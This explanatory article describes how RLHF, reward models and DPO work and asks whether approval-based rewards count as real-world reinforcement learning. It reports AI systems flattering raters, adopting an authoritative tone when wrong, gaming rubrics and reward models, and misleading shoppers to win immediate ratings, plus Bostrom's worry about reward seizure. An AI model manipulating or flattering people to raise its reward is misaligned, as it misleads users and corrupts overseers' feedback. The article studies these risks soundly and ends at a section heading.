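# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback count as real-world reinforcement learning, and can its reward teach models to manipulate people?

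## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, to produce outputs that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. In RLHF, the reward comes from human judgement, usually through a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is still a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant.

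Whether RLHF counts as real-world reinforcement learning is less clear, because a language model's reward comes from what somebody thinks of a piece of text, whereas a robot learning to walk gets its reward from what happens to it, such as falling over. This difference bears on the worry that models trained for approval will learn to win it by manipulating the people who give it. To judge how serious that worry is, we need to know fairly precisely what the training rewards.

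Before the method was used in chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's three-step training method became the template for the field.

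### From predicting text to answering

Nathan Lambert (2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" as an example in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts that 2026 model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues documents rather than reliably answering questions. It may well follow a quiz question with another one because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, quiz questions usually follow one another in the training text. It could likewise continue the moon-landing prompt with a line about volcanoes or the tides.

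Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. People write good replies to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the user sees one reply sampled from that distribution, so the same prompt can get different replies. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule for choosing replies a policy, and RLHF then changes the policy.

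The model then produces two replies to the moon-landing prompt. Reply A begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and goes on to describe spacecraft and samples. Reply B describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A person reads both and picks B, though nobody has written down what makes an explanation suitable for a small child. The method is attractive because people can often tell which of two replies is better even when they could not state the rule or write the better reply themselves.

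Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Other teams use a sliding scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. The winning reply only has to be better than the replies it was compared with, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

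### Turning choices into a score

Thousands of comparisons are still not a reward, because the reinforcement learning step needs a number for replies that no person has seen. A second network, the reward model, supplies it. It usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered so that it outputs a single score *r* for a prompt and a reply. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to people's choices:

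$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 0.4 and reply B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1.1, and *e* to the power 1.1 is about 3, so the predicted odds are three to one that a rater prefers B, which means raters should prefer B about 75% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

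Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator picked B. If the annotator picked A, which the model had rated less likely, the penalty is 1.39 and the correction is larger.

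The score therefore measures how reliably a reply wins comparisons, not how much better it is. If nearly every annotator slightly prefers B to A, B ends up with a much higher score. The judgements are also noisy. The annotators whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some annotators' choices and tested them on others'. The models predicted the choices of people in the training group 72% of the time, and of people outside it just under 70%. A reward model of this kind learns the shared taste of a hired group, and predicts a member's choice about as well as another member could.

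### The reinforcement learning step

Once there is a reward model, the policy can be trained without people scoring its replies. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm slightly changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with another prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step, none of which had human labels.

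The policy does not simply maximise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a reply drawn from the policy π, and π with the subscript "start" is the fine-tuned model from which training began. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over replies the policy now produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was trained on.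 On other text, training can lead the policy to produce replies that score very well but that nobody would like. This is called over-optimisation.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a reply is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by *Z* so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to derive direct preference optimisation, a method that needs less computation because it trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

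Suppose A and B are the only possible replies to the moon-landing prompt, and the starting model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. With β at 1, B's reward advantage of 1.1 triples its odds against A, raising its probability to 67%. With β at 0.5, B rises to 86%. With β at 0.1, A is drawn only about once in 40,000 replies. The first policy stops at 67% because beyond that point the divergence penalty grows faster than the expected reward. Moving B from 40% to 67% raises the expected reward from 0.84 to 1.13 and adds a penalty of 0.14, for a net gain. Moving B to 100% would raise the reward to 1.5, but the penalty would be 0.92, leaving the policy worse off than the starting model.

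Real training only approximates this solution because there are far too many possible replies to list, but the formula is still a good guide to what the procedure favours. The formula doesn't take into account why a reply scored well, so whether the reply is true, or whether a child would understand it, matters only to the extent that it affects the score.

The formula also multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply, so a reply with almost no probability remains rare unless its reward is exceptionally high. In practice, training may never sample that reply and so never score it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found this dependence in controlled experiments with automatically checked rewards. Reinforcement learning succeeded where the base model already put enough probability on the desired behaviour.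 The same presumably applies to undesired behaviour, and a base model's training text contains plenty of flattery, salesmanship and bluff.

### Who gives the feedback, and when

The person who preferred reply B only imagined the six-year-old in the example. This is normal in RLHF because the person judging a reply is usually not the person it is meant for.

Most of the comparisons in the classic recipe are annotator feedback, which means ratings from people a developer pays to judge outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test. They saw a prompt, a set of replies and written instructions. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator might misjudge what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Annotators judge a reply before it has had any effect,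 and they neither act on it nor experience the results.

At first, annotators had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Instead, they asked about things annotators could see in the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They also told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

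User feedback comes from people using the product for their own purposes. It includes thumbs-up ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, continued use, and whether users keep or discard an edit. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and train on which one the user selects. Lambert points out that feedback from chatbot users is sometimes used for training and sometimes only to compare models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case of training on it, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

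Users know why they asked a question and may find out whether the answer worked, so in those respects their feedback is better informed than that of paid raters. But a reply can play on a user's beliefs and feelings, and the user can give it a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, before trying the advice. Developers have noticed this problem even with paid raters. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. The concern is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of the truth.

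### The method in 2026

Developers no longer run the three steps just once, in order. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so RLHF is better seen as a continuing process than as a single algorithm. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models instead of human annotators, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. People do still provide some of it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

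Language models can also be trained with reinforcement learning that doesn't rely on human preferences. For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests, so there is no need to predict what people would prefer. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's group named it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular in 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and the growth in training compute has shifted towards it. In March 2026, Lambert judged that human preferences "haven't gone away" but were no longer the industry's main focus.

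A third source of reward covers replies that no program can check, such as an explanation of the moon landing for a child. Someone writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, which for this prompt might require words a six-year-old knows, correct facts and no more than five sentences. An AI grader marks the reply against each criterion, and the marks are combined into a single reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports an experiment in which using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Developers also mix types of reward. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Anthropic's later system card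 for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both language-model graders and deterministic rewards.

Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect, but the reward still depends on a judgement of the text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, which is not the same as achieving what the rubric's writer intended.

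### What counts as manipulation

A chatbot should influence people somewhat, since a good explanation changes what the listener believes. It is harder to say which influence is objectionable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four elements.

The first is incentive, which means that influencing people in a given way would raise the reward the system gets in training. The second is intent, which they use to mean that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its influence serves some objective. They say this makes no claim about machine minds. The third is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour, and the fourth is harm.

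Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to pin down. An incentive can exist without the system ever acting on it, and a model can manipulate without any incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in novels it was trained on. There is no agreed test for intent. For influence to be covert, a person must be unaware of something, but that could be the system's decision rule, its training or its existence. Judgments of harm depend on values. Making organ donation the default works partly through inertia, and many people approve of it. Condemning all deliberate influence, whether or not it causes harm, does not help much, because that would also condemn a program that picks maths exercises in order to teach.

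Carroll and colleagues come closest to requiring that manipulation be covert. They say that people who know they are being influenced are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. A more recent definition, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), also centres on covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. Manipulation does not require falsehood. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can recite true reports of recent crashes.

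Manipulation here means influencing people's beliefs, choices or ratings by means they would object to if they understood them, whether or not anyone intends it. The definition includes ratings because RLHF derives its reward from them. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without constraints, a system trained this way probably has an incentive to get annotators' approval by any means available, including manipulation. Their example is the authoritative tone that language models often take when they are wrong. One possible explanation is that the tone led annotators to approve incorrect answers and training then made it more common, although no designer had asked for it.

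## Is it reinforcement learning at all?

The last step of RLHF usually runs on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that researchers first tested on video games and simulated robots. Sceptics accept that PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, but they argue that the problem it solves for chatbots lacks nearly everything distinctive about reinforcement learning, and that a simpler method can solve it too. If they are right, worries that come from thinking about robots and game-playing programs may not apply to chatbots.

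### One prompt, one reply, one score

In the general reinforcement learning problem, a system in some state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward and ends up in a new state that depends partly on what it did. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

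The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *P* stands for the environment, which responds to the agent's actions. A robot that leans too far forward may not fall until a second later, so the training algorithm has to identify which earlier movement caused the fall. The robot also has to learn how the floor behaves by walking on it.

In the usual RLHF set-up for chatbots, the sum has a single term. The policy gets a prompt from a list, writes a reply and receives a score. The next prompt comes from the same list whatever the reply was. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler sees some information about the machines, pulls one lever and collects the payout, and the next round starts afresh. *RLHF without RL*, a blog-track article from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, concludes that RLHF is at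 best this one-step kind of reinforcement learning.

The article treats the flow of information as an even bigger problem. No person offers a new opinion during a training run. The only information new to the language model is in the annotators' rankings, since the model wrote the replies they ranked, and developers have already used those rankings to fit the reward model. On this view, RLHF is more like supervised learning than like a robot exploring a room. As evidence, ICLR Blogposts point out that two well-known RLHF libraries, trl and trlx, barely mention environments.

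Textbooks commonly introduce reinforcement learning with bandits, so the bandit argument shows only that RLHF is a very simple case of it. The information argument seems too broad, because it would also exclude a Go program that learns by playing against itself. That program gets nothing from outside the computer, since its programmers wrote down the rules before it started. It works out what follows from those rules by trying moves. Similarly, an RLHF run works out which replies the reward model scores highly, which nobody knows in advance. Developers of production systems also collect fresh preference data between runs, so new human judgements do arrive, though slowly.

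The rules of Go define winning, whereas a reward model only estimates what people would like.

### Karpathy's comparison with AlphaGo

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, based an argument on that difference in his August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*. DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo, by rewarding it for winning games, and it went on to beat the best human players. Karpathy imagined training it by RLHF instead. People would look at two board positions and choose the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, developers would train a reward model to imitate this human "vibe check", then train the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

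Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not have produced interesting results. A position that looks good to people may not be a winning one. Worse, training would soon over-optimise by finding strange positions that score very highly but are not good at all.

Chatbots have both problems. Their reward model scores how good an answer looks to raters, which is only a proxy for whether it solves the user's problem. Karpathy wrote that if training goes on too long, the model may start answering many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", because for some reason the reward model rates this as excellent. Developers can add such replies to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but with further training the chatbot finds others. So they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo's developers had no such reason to stop, because the rules of Go determine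 who has won and the program can't game them.

Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful, mainly because picking the best of several poems is easier than writing one. A good enough reward model can also penalise made-up claims.

Part of Karpathy's post is now out of date. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at production scale, because it is so hard to define an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Developers have since made a lot of progress with verifiable rewards, though jokes and summaries still have no automatic checker. Lambert now lists training on verifiable rewards as a separate stage alongside preference tuning.

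In The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, Karpathy calls reward functions "super sus" because they are unreliable and easy to game. He still expects this kind of fine-tuning to keep growing, and he sees promise in interactive environments where a model acts and sees the consequences.

Training with automatic checks also shows that the sceptics have been using two different tests. A maths problem with a checker still involves one prompt, one reply and one score, so by the bandit argument it is no more reinforcement learning than RLHF is. By Karpathy's standard it is much closer to real reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for getting the answer right. The choice of algorithm doesn't separate training with automatic checks from RLHF. As CBiddulph pointed out on the forum LessWrong, developers who want to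 train reasoning models on tasks without a correct answer already know how to build a reward model of subjective human preferences.

### Taking the reinforcement learning out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, gave the sceptics a different kind of evidence. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which each reply's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by *Z*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

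$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So anyone who knows the optimal policy can read the reward off it, except for the term with *Z*, which is impractical to compute. But *Z* depends only on the prompt and is the same for every reply to it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z* cancels. Writing *w* for the reply the annotator chose, *l* for the one the annotator rejected, and σ(*z*) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the penalty for one comparison becomes

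$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the penalty for fitting a reward model, with the policy in place of the reward model. In the moon-landing example with β at 1, training moved reply B from 40% to 67% and reply A from 60% to 33%. The logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability are 0.51 and −0.59, and their difference, 1.1, equals B's advantage in reward. A policy that has shifted this far implies that raters will prefer B 75% of the time.

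Developers can therefore train the policy directly on stored comparisons, as they would train any classifier. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, the method is attractive because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, only a single loss on preference pairs. The lecture also describes the fierce debate the method set off about how best to learn from preferences. The method also worked on large models. ICLR Blogposts cite TÜLU 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, whose DPO-trained version scored 95.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, against 89.4 for a version of GPT-3.5. The argument is that if supervised learning can optimise the same objective, reinforcement learning was never essential. The article concludes that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning.

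Mathematically, both methods arrive at the same policy if the comparisons determine a reward for every possible reply and the optimisation is perfect. But real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible replies, and the two methods treat the rest very differently.

Suppose there is a third reply, C, which gushes about what a clever child is asking and hardly mentions the moon. No annotator has ever compared it with anything. The starting model gives A 54%, B 36% and C 10%. Here are two policies that DPO might produce:

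| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| First trained policy | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Second trained policy | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Both policies have tripled B's odds against A, so both get the same DPO penalty on that comparison. The data therefore don't favour either policy, and what happens to C depends on how the network generalises. In an RLHF run, the second policy would write C seven times out of ten, and the reward model would score it each time. If the score were low, training would make C less likely. But if the reward model overrated flattery, even the first policy would write C often enough for training to make it more common. Training on the policy's own responses corrects some mistakes and leads the policy to exploit others, while DPO on a fixed set of comparisons does neither.

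Annotators' tastes can still shape a model trained with DPO. In the TÜLU 2 experiments, DPO made the model's answers longer, in line with earlier findings about RLHF.

### The case for calling it reinforcement learning

The original version of RLHF was reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots, which respond to every action, and changed only the source of the reward. They wrote that once a model of people's preferences supplied the reward, what remained was "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". So using human feedback does not by itself disqualify a method. But when RLHF was applied to chatbots, there was no longer a game or simulator responding to each action.

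A looser definition, which has come up in online debates about these methods, lets the chatbot version back in. On this definition, reinforcement learning is what developers need when some outputs are better than others but nobody can say, even afterwards, what the ideal output would have been. The system therefore has to try things and build on what does well. Pretraining doesn't qualify, because the text itself supplies the right next token. RLHF does, because nobody has the ideal explanation of the moon landing on file. Leaving out the divergence penalty, the basic update direction is

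$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where *b* is a baseline such as the average score for that prompt, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that makes the reply more likely. Training strengthens replies that score above the baseline and weakens those below it. There is no target reply anywhere in the expression, only the policy's own attempts and their scores.

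The process can also be described as many steps instead of one. A language model writes one token at a time, so each token can count as an action and the text so far as the state. The reward arrives only after the last token, and training has to spread the credit over possibly hundreds of choices. An opening such as "Imagine you are sitting on top of a rocket" gets no reward of its own. It becomes more common if replies that begin this way score well, so a model can learn an opening because of what it makes possible later in the reply.

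Sceptics can fairly answer that this environment is trivial, since the next state is just the old text with one more token on the end. In fact the two descriptions are the same mathematics. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so with one undiscounted score at the end, the update above comes out the same whether a reply is one action or five hundred. It would be odd for anything about risk to depend on which description somebody prefers.

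Longer conversations differ because the user replies. If the model asks the parent how much the child already knows about space, the parent's answer affects the rest of the conversation, and neither the model nor its developers can compute that answer in advance. If training then scores the whole conversation, the one-step description no longer fits. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper, models this interaction explicitly. It trains assistants through "assistance games", in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and share a reward function that the assistant is at first unsure about. The paper presents this as a way to avoid drawbacks of RLHF, including its neglect of the interactive side of helping someone.

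RLHF therefore has the strongest claim to be reinforcement learning when the environment is a human being. The person's beliefs and feelings are then part of the state that the model's actions can change, so deciding what to call RLHF does not settle whether it is safe.

### A forum dispute in 2024

Some of these points came up in March 2024, in an argument on LessWrong about whether chatbots are evidence about older fears of reinforcement learning. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had warned that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning might seize control of its own reward signal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), the AI researcher Alex Turner called this a misunderstanding. Turner argued that the reward in modern methods controls how training changes the parameters, and doesn't by itself create a system that seeks reward. Turner added that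 reinforcement learning, including RLHF, was among the best tools available for making AI systems behave well.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that Turner had changed the subject. In RLHF, people rate a network's outputs. In reinforcement learning as Bostrom's generation understood it, a system acts autonomously in the world and receives a reward that is a function of the world. On this view, good experiences with RLHF would be little evidence about how the autonomous kind would turn out.

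Another commenter answered that the real divide is between online and offline learning. Online methods, in which a system keeps learning from its own new behaviour, have long been less stable. The commenter blamed this for most of the famous failures, such as the boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled collecting points and never finished the race. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of data, and the commenter said they are surprisingly robust even to a badly chosen reward. The first commenter replied that offline methods are robust because they avoid what the data don't cover, but people want AI precisely to do new things.

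Both distinctions are sound, and neither can replace the other. A company could train a model on last year's records of which customers came back, which would be offline learning with a reward from the world. Ordinary RLHF with a reward model is the reverse, since the model learns from fresh attempts but its reward comes from judgements of text. Another commenter on the same post came closer to combining the two distinctions, and took Bostrom to be describing a system that both learns online and maximises long-term consequences. The commenter conceded that plain RLHF at least superficially lacks that combination, but said AI developers had already moved beyond plain RLHF.

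### AlphaZero and the hired workers

A thought experiment from a related discussion separates two roles that people can play in training. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. Suppose a company instead hired Go players over the internet, from beginners to experts, and trained the program only on games against them. The workers would affect what it learned, but it would not imitate them, follow their advice or do what they wanted. It would learn to exploit weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strategies none of them had ever thought of.

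If the workers want the program to play cautiously, about all they can do is wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose. This achieves nothing if the program was sure to win anyway. They would also find it hard to play worse in exact proportion to how cautious a move was, especially when caution is a style that shows only over the course of fifty moves. By contrast, an RLHF annotator who wants caution compares two replies and picks the more cautious one.

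The example was meant to show how different RLHF is, and it succeeds on the matter of steering. But annotators also have weaknesses. If an authoritative tone wins them over, as Carroll and colleagues suggested, training will exploit that, much as the Go program would keep attacking a corner that its opponents defend badly. Good intentions don't prevent this, because annotators can't correct for what they fail to notice. They set the goal only where they can judge well, and are closer to the hired Go players elsewhere.

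### Properties that matter more than the name

The term "reinforcement learning" is broad enough to cover ordinary next-token prediction. Suppose a model guesses the next token and receives a reward of 1/*p* whenever it guesses correctly, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. Averaged over guesses, the reinforcement learning update is then identical to the supervised one, so the name alone is no reason to fear the first and trust the second.

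Asking how much freedom the reward leaves is more useful than asking whether the training counts as reinforcement learning. A two-legged robot that earns a reward only at the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away could get there by walking, or by exploiting a simulator bug that throws it across the map. A reward for every correctly placed foot rules out almost everything except walking. With only the mountaintop reward, the robot would probably learn nothing, because it would never reach the top by chance, which makes such rewards less alarming in practice. For a language model, the freedom depends on what the reward measures, whether training scores new attempts, and how long after an action its results still count towards the reward.

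| Training set-up | What decides the reward | Does training score new attempts? | How far ahead credit reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored comparisons | Annotators' judgement of the text | No | End of the reply |
| RLHF with a reward model | A prediction of that judgement | Yes | End of the reply |
| Maths with an automatic checker | Whether the answer is correct | Yes | End of the reply |
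| Live multi-turn training on user ratings | The user's judgement after talking to the model | Yes | End of the conversation |
| AlphaGo's self-play | Who wins | Yes | End of the game |

The second column matters most for manipulation, because misleading a person can raise any reward that depends on a person's judgement, but it can't make a wrong answer pass a sound maths checker. When the reward depends on judgement, scoring new attempts lets the model learn ways of misleading people that nobody demonstrated, and a longer reach gives it time to influence someone before they give a rating. Standard RLHF bases its reward on human judgement and scores new attempts, but its reach ends with the reply. Live training on whole conversations extends that reach, and the rating comes from the person the model has been talking to.

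## What would make it real-world reinforcement learning?

Engineers usually use "real-world reinforcement learning" to mean reinforcement learning that has to work outside a simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that researchers meet when they move from games to data centres, drones or drug therapies. There is often no spare copy of the system to practise on, so every experiment has real consequences, and the reward may take months to arrive. If the system serves people, as a recommender does, its developers can't observe what those people are thinking.

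"Real-world" in this sense refers more to a set of difficulties than to where a system learns, so a system can qualify without learning live. The first difficulty on the 2019 list is learning from fixed logs from an earlier control system. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, put learning on live systems first and learning from logs eighth. They then studied the difficulties in simulations of walking figures and a pole on a cart, adding problems such as delays.

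A standard RLHF run faces few of those obstacles. The policy can write a million bad replies without affecting any users, and the reward model scores each one immediately. Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward model takes the place of an environment and was trained on a closed set of preference data that doesn't match end users.

In a second sense, which is more useful for thinking about manipulation, reinforcement learning is real-world if its reward depends on events outside the training set-up that the model's outputs helped to cause. For example, a program that controls an office's heating and gets its reward from the energy bill meets this definition. A program that plays chess against itself doesn't, because its games happen inside the training set-up.

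### Four questions

Even this definition runs together several things that can vary separately.

*Does training score outputs from the current model?* RLHF with a reward model does, and DPO on stored comparisons doesn't.

*Does the reward depend on the output itself or on a later event?* An inspector can grade a teacher's lesson plan by reading it or by looking at the pupils' later exam results. Both grades are about teaching, but only the one based on exam results would fall if the lesson went badly.

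*Who or what reacts?* A model can flatter an annotator or a user, but not a compiler. The user may also act on the reply and come back the next day with different beliefs because of it.

How far ahead training credits consequences can be measured in waiting time or in the number of further actions. A clinic could wait a month to score one piece of advice and still credit only that reply. A companion chatbot's developer could credit Monday's greeting with a subscription that the user renews on Friday, forty messages later. The second arrangement covers less time, but it lets a model learn to use one message to set up a benefit it gets from a later one.

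### Advice judged on reading, and a month later

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they take painkillers for headaches about fifteen days a month. Reply A warns that the tablets may be causing some of the headaches, suggests seeing a doctor about cutting down, and adds that the first couple of weeks could be unpleasant. Reply B is sympathetic, recommends water and sleep, and tells the person to carry on with the tablets. Suppose that A is right about this person.

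One way to reward the model is to have a rater read both replies and choose the better one. This is an approval reward, because the rater judges the replies before anyone knows their consequences. An outcome reward instead depends on what happens after the patient uses the advice, such as how many headaches the patient has over the next month.

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, described the thinking behind RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible strategy is for people to evaluate a model's actions "based on how much we expect to like their consequences", and then to train the model to produce actions they rate highly. Raters are therefore supposed to think about the headaches as well as the prose. But the reward depends on what they expect, so B's score doesn't change if B leaves the patient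 worse off. The first reason Christiano lists for why simple versions might fail is that consequences are hard to evaluate.

The difference can be written down. Let *U* be the benefit of a reply *y*, measured here in headache days avoided per month. A careful rater's approval is the benefit the rater expects after reading, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{rater}}[U \mid y]}_{\text{approval}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}[U \mid y]}_{\text{actual average benefit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rater}}[U \mid y]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}[U \mid y]\big)}_{\text{the rater's error}}$$

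Suppose advice A would prevent six headache days a month, but its gloomy tone leads the rater to expect only three. Advice B would add one headache day, but the rater expects it to prevent five. B wins on approval, five to three, because the rater overestimates B by six days and underestimates A by three. A reward based on the actual outcome doesn't include these errors, so A wins, six to minus one. Approval can rise because the advice got better or because the rater became more hopeful, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

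In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of a judgement matters. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, with language models playing the customers. One version learned from ratings that the simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they had bought had the 8K resolution they needed. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

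| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants scored almost equally well when judged on the spot. A difference appeared only after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The set-up favoured this result because buyers couldn't see the product's features and had to trust what the assistant said about them. But people also have to take much real advice on trust, including advice about headaches.

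David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make a broader case for rewarding outcomes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they call approval "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because a system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would replace it with "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. For example, a health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), disputes their suggestion that making such agents follow human commands would be straightforward.

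Grounded rewards can come from people. Silver and Sutton count a user's report of how much a headache hurts as grounded, because the user gives it after trying the treatment. They also count "likes", which is harder to accept. A user may like a piece of advice after trying it or right after reading it, and in the second case the like is a non-expert's prejudgement.

Outcome rewards are also hard to collect. Headaches come and go for many reasons, so developers would need many patients to tell A from B, and some of those patients would receive bad advice. Outcomes may also be delayed, as in Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' healthcare example, where a treatment's effects may appear hours or months later. With an approval reward, a doctor can reject dangerous advice before anyone follows it.

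### Supervising the work instead of the result

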